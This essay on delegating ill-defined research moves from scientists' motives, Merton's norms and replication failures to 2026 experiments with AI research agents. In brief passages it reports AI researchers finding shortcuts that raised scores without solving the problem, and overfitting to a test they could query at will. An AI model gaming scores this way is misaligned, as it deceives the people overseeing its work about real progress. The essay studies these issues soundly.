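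Working scientists who care more about salary also don't seem to care less about intellectual challenge. In Sauermann and Cohen's data, the correlation between the importance people gave to each was 0.01. Their survey could not test whether paying someone more would make them less curious. The evidence supports caution about small bonuses for interesting work and about rewards that an employer might later withdraw, but it doesn't support paying scientists badly.

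### Loving the puzzle

The scientist in Besley and Ghatak's model wants the principal's project to succeed. A scientist who wants challenge and independence may work just as hard, but her effort helps the principal only when the problem that interests her is also useful to the principal. Suppose the foundation needs routine toxicity tests, which she values at 5, and she has noticed an odd side effect that she values explaining at 25. She will study the side effect unless the foundation makes the tests worth at least 20 more to her. Bell Labs had a similar conflict with Jansky over radio noise from space.

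An organization may still want to hire someone whose aims differ from its own. In a 2007 paper on the motives of public officials, the economist Canice Prendergast argued that when pay can't provide strong incentives, it can be best to hire biased people, because they care more about the outcome and so work harder. Some agencies do better with officials who favour clients more than the government does, and others with officials who are more hostile to clients.

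The same reasoning can apply to research. Suppose there are two approaches to a disease, and a foundation that can't pay bonuses values success with the better one at 40. An impartial scientist values success at 10 and always picks the better approach. She succeeds 10% of the time, so the foundation gets 4 on average. An enthusiast values success at 40, but only with her favourite approach, and she succeeds 40% of the time. Half the time her approach is the wrong one and her success is worthless to the foundation, but the foundation still gets 8 on average (0.5 × 0.4 × 40). A foundation could also want hostile scientists, for example to check a popular result, as DARPA wanted hackers who would enjoy breaking into its helicopter.

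But an enthusiast is a bad judge of when to abandon her approach, so somebody else has to be able to stop the work. Prendergast also found that letting people choose their own jobs may not produce the bias the principal wants. A job with a lot of discretion attracts both the people the principal most wants to hire and those it least wants, because both care a great deal about the outcome.

### Pretending to care

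Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see what motivates each applicant. In practice, applicants can repeat an employer's mission statement at the interview. Once showing commitment helps people get jobs, it becomes a less reliable sign of what motivates them. Tirole (2009), in *Motivation intrinsèque, incitations et normes sociales*, makes the related point that the meaning of good deeds changes when people receive money or publicity for them.

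Motivated applicants can instead have a reason to hide their motivation. In the first example, a scientist who values success at 20 gets a bonus of 10. If she convinces the foundation that she cares only about money, it will offer her a bonus of 20, and her expected gain, after subtracting the cost of her effort, rises from 4.5 to 8. Applicants may therefore hide their commitment from an employer that uses bonuses and fake it for one that relies on commitment alone.

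A lower salary can separate scientists who are committed to a mission from those who are indifferent to it, without anyone having to ask. Suppose a charity's laboratory pays 85, a company pays 100 for similar work, and the charity's mission is worth 25 to a committed scientist and nothing to an indifferent one. The committed scientist joins the charity, where the job is worth 110 to her, and the indifferent one goes to the company.

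This fails if the indifferent scientist has no other job to go to, since 85 is better than nothing. During the Depression, for example, taking a job at Bell Labs was little evidence of a physicist's motives. It also fails if the job has other attractions. If having the charity on a résumé is worth 20 to any scientist, committed or not, the indifferent one gets 105 there and applies too. An easy life could be worth as much to her, and slacking is easiest to get away with when the employer cannot judge the work. Pretending to be committed is therefore easiest in ill-defined research, where employers depend most on commitment.

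Employers can make pretending harder by relying on evidence that takes years to fake. A doctorate is one example, because few people who dislike research will spend five or more years on it for low pay. Another is long observation, like Taylor's before he hired for PARC. A pay cut is a cruder test, because it also turns away committed scientists who have debts or families to support.

People must also be able to leave after they have joined. If the charity changes its mission and the committed scientist now values the job at only 5 beyond her salary, she should move to the company. If a visa, a pension or a narrow specialty keeps her from leaving, she stays for the 85 with little reason to work hard, and the charity may take years to notice.

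## How do shared norms catch errors that no manager sees?

A scientist who has stopped caring about her employer's mission may fool the employer for years, but other scientists read her papers and sometimes try to use her results. If they find a mistake, they may say so in public. No manager organizes this checking, yet funders who can't judge research themselves depend on it. Sociologists and philosophers have offered two explanations for it: the rules of conduct that scientists share and their competition for credit.

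### Merton's four norms

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described the rules he thought bound scientists everywhere. No written code listed them, so he inferred them from what scientists praised and what made them indignant.

| Norm | What it asks of scientists | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Judge claims by impersonal standards and open careers to anyone with talent | Rejecting sound work or able people because of nationality, race, religion or class |
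| "Communism" (shared results) | Publish findings and claim nothing for them except recognition | Secrecy and private ownership of knowledge |
| Disinterestedness | Keep personal gain out of scientific claims | Fraud, quackery and taking advantage of laypeople's ignorance |
| Organized skepticism | Suspend judgement until the evidence is in | Treating any belief as too sacred to examine |

Merton was writing while Nazi physicists were contrasting "Aryan" science with the work of Jews. He also recalled that in the First World War, scientists on both sides accused the enemy's researchers of dishonesty and incompetence. He did not think such episodes refuted his account, because people would not have condemned them as bias without a norm of universalism. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both obeying a norm and breaking it can count as evidence for the theory.

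Scientists can follow the norm of disinterestedness without being unselfish. Merton saw no good evidence that they were more honest than other people. He attributed what he called the "virtual absence of fraud" in science to rival experts' ability to test results, which means that cheating seldom benefits the cheater. Summerlin's painted mice and the paper mills show that he underestimated fraud. But his explanation does predict that fraud will be common where few readers can check the work, as in journals that published thousands of papers far outside their own subjects.

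### The Moon scientists

Ian Mitroff tested Merton's account of scientific norms on the scientists who studied the Apollo lunar rocks. AIP's *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008) records 271 interviews he held between Apollo 11 and Apollo 16. His *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) draws on three and a half years of studying 42 of the most prestigious of these scientists.

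Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has an opposite that scientists also follow. They judge claims partly by who makes them, keep results secret, pursue their own interests and hold on to their theories dogmatically. He did not think science would be better without these counter-norms. In a passage quoted on the LIBLICENSE mailing list, he argues that each norm restrains another and that "if any were unrestrained, science would probably collapse."

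The counter-norms could help. A scientist with 50 new papers to read will sensibly start with those by people whose work has held up before. Someone who keeps a result secret for a month can check it without losing credit for it. A scientist who is stubborn about an unpopular theory may test it more thoroughly than a neutral colleague would. The same habits also protect mistakes, and Mitroff's interviews could not show how often. His subjects were also unusual, since they were famous and competing over a small supply of rocks.

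*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) reports a much larger survey about the same norms, answered by 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists with NIH funding. Most subscribed to the ideals, but on average they saw other scientists' behaviour as closer to the counter-norms than to the norms. The gap between the ideals and how they thought colleagues behaved was especially large.

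Respondents may have been too pessimistic about their colleagues. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found that social scientists consistently underestimated how many people in their discipline had ever posted data or code online. But *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a review of surveys in which over 14% of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by peers, and up to 72% said they had witnessed questionable practices.

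Not everyone accepts the ideals either. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, small majorities of researchers supported sharing, universalism and skepticism, but a small majority also said researchers should change their interests to get funding. A principal may not mind, since many funders steer research by paying scientists to change their interests.

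### Credit for coming first

Scientists who don't care about the norms may still behave usefully because they want credit. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and anyone who makes it later gets little or none. Merton pointed out that recognition is the only property a scientist has in a discovery and that she has to publish to get it, so even a selfish scientist has a reason to share.

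Philosophers have since argued that the priority rule also affects what scientists work on. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. If all chemists had worked on whichever theory looked best, nobody would have developed the rival that replaced it.

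Suppose ten chemists can work on theory A, which has a 70% chance of being right, or theory B, which has a 30% chance. If *n* chemists work on the right theory, the chance that one of them proves it is *n* ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 33% for one chemist and 83% for ten. The first chemist to prove it gets 100 units of credit, and everyone working on that theory is equally likely to be first.

| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | Chance of a discovery | Average credit for each chemist on A | Average credit for each chemist on B |
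|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 5.8 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 67.3% | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 71.0% | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 72.4% | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 72.5% | 8.8 | 5.0 |

If every chemist works on the theory more likely to be true, all ten choose A, and the chance of a discovery is 58%. But a chemist who wants credit can expect 10 units by working alone on B, against 5.8 on A, so she switches. A second chemist follows, raising his expected credit from 6.4 to 7.5. Switching would lower a third chemist's expected credit from 7.0 to 6.0, so eight stay on A and two work on B. The chance of a discovery is then 71%, close to the best possible 72.5%, although nobody planned it. Chemists who cared only about finding the answer could do slightly better, but four would have to volunteer for a theory they thought was probably false.

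*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule that only the first discoverer gets credit as a way to allocate scientists to research programs so that society benefits most. The rule works well when a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Suppose one program succeeds 80% of the time and a slower one succeeds 30% of the time, independently. The slower program's success is useful only when the faster program fails, which happens 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). A funder who rewarded every success would reward the slower program 30% of the time and attract too many people to it, while the priority rule rewards it 6% of the time.

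These models assume that scientists know the odds and how many people are working on each approach, but in practice both are hard to know. A famous scientist may also get credit for work that others did first. The bigger problem for a principal is that the rule gives scientists little reason to check each other's results, because someone who confirms a finding is second by definition.

### How often results hold up

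Replication projects, which ask the same question again with new data, measure how much error gets through. According to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, researchers who repeated 100 psychology studies in the early 2010s matched the original result only 39% of the time. Fewer than half of the results from 50 cancer-biology experiments were replicated.

DARPA later paid for a larger test in the social sciences called SCORE, which grew to include 865 researchers. Adam Russell, a manager there, wanted to know whether AI could predict which studies to trust, but scientists first needed more data on which ones replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 49% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction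 as the original. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications, so a typical effect explained about 6% of the variation in an outcome in the originals and about 1% in the replications.

The share of original findings that were true could be well above the 49% that replicated. Suppose false findings replicate by luck 2.5% of the time. If true findings replicate 99% of the time, which is about what the size of the new studies would suggest if the published effects were accurate, a 49% replication rate implies that about 48% of the findings were true. But if true effects are smaller than the published ones, and replicate only 70% of the time, the same rate implies that 69% were true.

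The replication rate also depends on how one defines success. It ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions that Tyner and colleagues tried. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examined these methods and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Replication projects are therefore better for judging a literature than for judging a particular author.

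Laboratory biology does no better. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, asked laboratories in Brazil to repeat experiments that used three common methods. It judged 90 replications of 45 experiments to be valid, and 20% to 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The replicating laboratories often departed from their own registered protocols, so they may have caused some of the failures. Results also tended to replicate less well when the original paper's last author, usually the head of the laboratory, published more often. One would expect this if careless methods help laboratories publish.

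When scientists follow Merton's norm of sharing, others can do an easier check by rerunning the original analysis on the original data. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reran the analyses in 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. They could reproduce more than 85% of the claims. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant in the same direction. More experienced checkers found more problems, so the true figure may be lower.

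In these journals, the share of papers that came with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed an editor to enforce the rule, much of the improvement came within a year. Economists' willingness to share presumably did not change much in that year, so a norm that many people already accept may still need someone whose job is to enforce it.

### What happens to findings that fail

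Finding an error does little good if scientists go on using the result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) tracked citations of 80 papers in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. Three replication projects had tested these papers, which came from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

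Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the results well, so the journals' reviewers could probably have seen the risk. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest, but could not test, that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

Studies of citations before and after a failed replication suggest that papers are cited only slightly less afterward. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) estimated an average fall of 14% over 14 years for 228 papers, and the effect grew over time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, a study of 98 articles, found a fall of 5% to 9%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Less than 3% of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication.

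Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a much larger effect. Clancy reviews the evidence in *Does Science Self-Correct?*. Within a year, retracted biomedical papers received 45% as many citations as the papers published next to them, and this later fell to 20%. Citations to the author's earlier papers also fell by about 10% after a few years if somebody else reported the problem. If the author reported it, there was no detectable loss.

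When a paper with several authors was retracted, their other work lost citations, except that authors in the top 10% by publications or citations saw almost no effect. This may be reasonable if a junior author usually made the mistake, but it may also reflect readers' reluctance to blame famous people. Papers on similar topics by unconnected authors also lost citations, so scientists have some interest in keeping others in their field honest.

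Citations are only a proxy for what retraction does to a career, and these studies don't show how many authors lost grants or left science. The risk of retraction is also low. One of the studies put the rate at 1.4 per 10,000 papers in biology and medicine. At that rate, a scientist who published 100 papers would have about a 1.4% chance of having one retracted.

### Bread from air and gold from the sea

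John Ioannidis, a medical researcher who studies research methods, argues in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that science does not correct its errors by default. He points out that without replication, nobody can separate genuine discoveries from fallacies. He thinks unchallenged fallacies may make up most of the evidence in some fields, including many areas of psychology. A field's credibility can get worse over time.

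The usual reply is that some sciences correct themselves quickly. Von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, gives cold fusion as an example. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at low temperature, and within six months several laboratories had reported failing to replicate it.

His main case dates from 1900, when Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's most eminent chemists, announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which could have led to cheap fertilizer. He offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. Carl Bosch, a junior BASF chemist, could produce only a few drops with it. He eventually worked out that the nitrogen was coming from an impurity in the iron Ostwald had used as a catalyst. Ostwald dismissed him as a "know-nothing chemist", but could not make the process work at BASF either, and withdrew his patent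 application.

Von Hippel thinks chemistry corrected the error because BASF needed the process to work, and because a chemist must specify the temperature, pressure and catalyst. A psychologist whose result fails to replicate can blame some difference in the setting. A disappointing school reform is also easier to explain away than a failure to produce ammonia.

He also tells a story in which a chemist was slow to catch an error. Fritz Haber, who made ammonia from air nine years after Ostwald's announcement, tried after the First World War to extract gold from seawater to pay Germany's reparations. He relied on an 1878 estimate of how much gold the sea contains. He didn't discover until 1923, on an ocean liner that his backers had fitted with a laboratory, that the concentration was more than 10,000 times lower than he expected. The Brazilian results are another reason not to assume that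 natural scientists catch their errors. Having a quick practical test seems to matter more for catching errors than the subject does.

### What correction needs

Errors come out more easily when independent groups can repeat the work, when others need the result for their own work, and when somebody gains by exposing a mistake. Correction also takes time, and it works better when others can later identify the authors and make them bear the consequences of bad work.

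Tests in two laboratories are independent only if they can go wrong separately. In that case, a false result with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 0.25% chance of passing both. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure, so that both find the same wrong answer. Laboratories run by one professor's former students may share such faults.

BASF met most of the other conditions. It stood to pay a million marks for a process that didn't work, so it kept Bosch on the problem and backed him against a famous chemist. The estimate of gold in seawater survived for 45 years, partly because nobody needed it enough to check. Most published findings are more like the gold estimate, in that few people need them enough to check. A funder can pay people to replicate results, as DARPA did in its SCORE program, but it will rarely get the answer in time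 for a grant renewal. The SCORE replications appeared at least seven years after the papers they tested.

Merton thought the norm of disinterestedness worked in practice because scientists were accountable to their peers. The retraction studies partly support him, since authors lose standing when others expose their errors and keep it when they report the errors themselves. But concern for reputation does little to restrain someone who is already eminent or about to leave science. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy propose making journal editors accountable too. A journal would print the editor's name on each paper and ask the editor to comment if the result later failed to replicate.

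## How do AI researchers perform when the goal is loosely stated?

Companies now delegate research to AI systems as well as to people. In the experiments of 2026, an AI researcher is a language model that can read papers, write and run code, and work for days with little supervision. These systems have solved many listed mathematical problems, where a proof is either right or wrong. Several groups have also tried them on looser goals, and the results depended heavily on whether the AI researchers had access to a score while they worked.

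### A vague direction with an exact score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which a weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels alone. The goal was to find a training method that lets the stronger model overcome the weak model's mistakes.

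share of gap recovered = (stronger model's score − teacher's score) ÷ (stronger model's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chatbot answers 60% of the time, and the stronger model would do so 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the stronger model to 70% recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

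The 0.97 overstates the AI researchers' performance, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and tune their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new kinds of data, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap for mathematics and 0.47 for computer code. The second-best recovered 0.75 for mathematics but made the code results worse.

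Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems. The method had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. It corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the stronger model's own predictions, and on the production data those predictions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they got the predictions from the model, since they tried only one simple way. But they also found that AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

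In several of these experiments, AI researchers also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and the experimenters had to exclude those results.

### Where to start nine copies of one model

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was to use tools for examining a model's internals, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second group of nine had no assigned starting points. They soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own answers, and progressed more slowly. The second group's final result was almost three times the human result, and the first group's was more than four times.

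Kitcher's chemists spread out across theories because one who worked alone on an unpopular theory could expect more credit. Copies of one model probably favor the same ideas, and they have no careers that would benefit from choosing different ones. Whoever delegates to them therefore has to assign them different directions, which took only a sentence or so of instruction for each copy.

The AI researchers did worse with more detailed instructions. In smaller trials, prescribing a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing worked worse than prescribing none, because it rushed them into full-scale training before they had run a small test of an idea's main assumption. Giving them specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked much worse. The best instructions were about as loose as those Kelly gave his semiconductor physicists.

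Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. If one idea in a hundred is excellent, 300 ideas have a 95% chance of including at least one excellent idea. But this helps only if somebody can recognize it with little effort, as the score made possible here.

### Against experienced researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI researchers ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

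The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five public tests of the behaviour. A method that closed 90% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests but made no progress on a third would score zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a test that the AI researchers had never seen.

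For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues did the coding. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

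The people were at a large disadvantage because they could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, and there were only about four ideas per failure, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, and conclude that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

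In a cleaner test of delegation, they started each of 30 new runs from a human idea, told the AI researchers to try it faithfully before changing or abandoning it, and compared the results with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Giving five AI researchers five different human ideas did not help either.

This seems to conflict with the benefit Wen and colleagues found from assigning directions. One possible reason is that the failures Chen and colleagues studied are already well researched, and every run began with a survey of published methods, so the obvious approach was often good. On sycophancy, 98% of the AI researchers' methods were variations on a single published idea. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the AI researchers produced more unusual methods. In broader audits, these did much better than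 the usual methods on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research taste directly with *TasteVal*. The test gives an AI a problem and measures how well the AI designs experiments and interprets the results.

The study uses eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every test, writes the code, runs it and reports back. This keeps programming skill from deciding the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same AI programmer after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading. Everyone had 40 hours on a single processor. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

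efficiency = processor time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ processor time the AI needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it typically needed less than half the expert's processor time. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because results varied greatly between problems. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. These models have therefore improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

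Experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the published literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the cause may be the problems or the short budget.

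The experiment leaves out choosing the problem, the part of research taste that matters most when the goal is ill-defined. It also gives quick, clean scores, which real research seldom does.

### Taking the score away

To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems. The AI knew a score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts Claude was measured against had also seen their scores.

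In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and asked it to write a whole paper on each. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus processors for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

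The AI researchers did the engineering almost without help, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the tests failed. They tended to stop too soon, as the Glasgow physicists did at first. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The AI researchers mostly responded by adding caveats, and both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

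Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They also had their own preferred answers. But an unlucky choice of reviewer probably doesn't explain scores this low, and a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, since Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on TasteVal, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4.8.

### A laboratory made of AI researchers

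*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports better results from changing how the AI researchers worked together. Its system, Station, starts with six AI researchers running on models from three companies. The researchers choose their own directions, publish papers in an internal archive and build on each other's findings. An AI supervisor makes each one submit a proposal and stick to it for a fixed period. At regular intervals, each must also stop and consider whether human researchers would care about its work.

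Du and Chung gave AI systems the research questions from three recent conference papers, without the papers' findings or internet access. They had divided the findings into 33 pieces beforehand. Station's reports recovered an average of 62.7% of the pieces per paper. A multi-agent version of OpenAI's Codex recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered at most 20.6%.

On one paper, removing both the supervisor and the periodic reflection cut recovery from 75.8% to 57.9%. That was still far above the other systems, so most of Station's advantage came from other features, perhaps the mix of models or the shared archive. One of the papers dates from 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data, but the rival systems used some of the same models and did poorly on it.

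The AI researchers could not see the list of findings, but the list is still a kind of score, and it counts only what people had already discovered. So Du and Chung asked an author of one paper to rate 24 proposals from Station that went beyond the paper's findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, saying they dwelt on minor details.

Station did better on a question with no paper to match. It investigated how one model can pass a preference, such as a liking for cats, to another through training data that consists only of numbers. It found patterns that a human team also reported in a paper released after the models' training data ended. It also found a new way to restore the transfer when it failed. People had to pick these findings out of the output and check them.

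### Can AI tell a good proposal from a bad one?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Researchers at first agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the study had kept only their strong preferences. It rose to 77% when the study kept only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores. On the remaining 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

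This suggests that AI judgement is well behind, although with so few pairs each model's figure could be off by about ten points. The models were also scored against human opinion, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

AI systems do much better when the answer is already known. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored near the test's maximum.

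Choosing the next step in a project falls somewhere between the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Adjusting the goal together

People can also refine a loose goal while the AI researcher works on it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) studied this at Meta by asking the company's Muse Spark model to create benchmarks, sets of test problems that measure what AI researchers can do. A good benchmark has to be hard, but also fair and worth solving. Other AI systems attempted the problems, and a lower score meant a harder benchmark. AI judges threw out versions with faults such as leaked answers.

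One benchmark tested whether an AI could tell if a paper's authors had answered a reviewer's objection. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building any of the benchmarks.

| Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|
| None (the AI also chose the subject) | 98.0 |
| One sentence stating the aim | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 65.9 |

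Advice during the work helped too. Progress on a benchmark about hidden faults in training code had stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two, and in one half a person gave instructions to set a longer job, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaved. That half produced a harder benchmark, on which Muse Spark scored 64.2, against 88.1 in the half without advice.

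The evidence comes from a few runs, and the judges were copies of the model that built the benchmarks. The detailed specification also came with sources that a person had selected, so it is unclear whether the specification or the sources helped more. Still, there is an informative contrast with Wen and colleagues, whose AI researchers needed only a hint because they could tell from the score whether an idea worked. Much of the difficulty in building a benchmark is deciding what is worth measuring, and a brief hint left most of that undecided.

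### What the laboratories say

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research in August significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

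These two statements are consistent, because people can still be the bottleneck when AI leads a large share of the projects. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

Google DeepMind was more cautious at first. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

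The companies' figures are hard to compare because a code change is much smaller than a research project and "leading" depends on who is rating. The October report deserves more weight than the November remark because it was based on measurements, while the remark came from an interview, though the work may also have sped up between October and November. Both companies have commercial reasons to seem ahead.

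### The steps people kept

| Experiment | Who chose the question | Who defined success | Who chose the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | People | People | AI, from vague starting points |
| Chen and colleagues | People | People | AI, sometimes starting from a human idea |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | People | People | AI |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | People, by reviewing the paper | AI |
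| Du and Chung | People | People, out of the AI's sight | AI |
| Li and colleagues | People or AI | AI, within general rules from people | AI, sometimes with advice |

Defining success took a lot of work. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their problems took about 30 hours to design and build. Chen and colleagues found that when their AI researchers tried to improve results on only one test, the resulting method did not carry over to other tests, so the approach worked partly because people had chosen several different tests.

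Of these studies, only Li and colleagues' had an AI researcher pick its own subject. That researcher produced the easiest benchmark in their comparison with Claude Opus 5. They call deciding which problems are worth making hard "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate."

People also interpreted the results. Wen and colleagues had to work out why a method that had done well on small models had no effect in production. They say that understanding and checking the AI researchers' methods has so far taken them far less time than inventing methods themselves. They expect this work to get harder if AI researchers aim only to raise a score, because people may not be able to follow some of the methods that raise it.

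## Would these methods work on AI researchers?

People may accept a method they cannot follow if they trust whoever produced it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count open-ended research among the tasks whose results are hard to verify, and conclude that a principal delegating such tasks needs either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. Ouchi (1979) made a similar argument about laboratories. Most of the methods principals use with scientists are ways of finding or creating people they can trust, and these methods rely on facts about people that may not hold for an AI system.

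### What each method assumes

| Method | What it relies on in people | Does it hold for an AI researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Years of hard, poorly paid study show commitment and form values | No, although testing a model is easier than testing a person |
| Mission | People can refuse work they do not believe in | Mostly not |
| Research taste | Scientists learn from different teachers | Partly, but all copies of a model learned the same things |
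| Program managers | One manager can follow all the teams, and researchers object to bad plans | Doubtful on both counts |
| Peer review | Reviewers make different mistakes, and papers take effort to write | Not if the reviewers are copies of one model |
| Shared norms | Rivals gain by exposing errors | Only if somebody arranges it |
| Reputation | People have one lasting identity and a career to lose | A model has a record but no career |

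A doctorate is evidence of commitment because people choose to do one. An AI researcher did not choose its training, so the training shows only what its developer rewarded. Testing an AI researcher is much easier than testing a scientist. Taylor watched scientists for years before he hired them for PARC, while a principal can give a model a hundred trial projects in a week and apply the results to every copy. But the results go out of date quickly as new versions appear. The experiments of 2026 used at least four versions of Claude Opus, and Ouchi thought a clan could not cope with high turnover.

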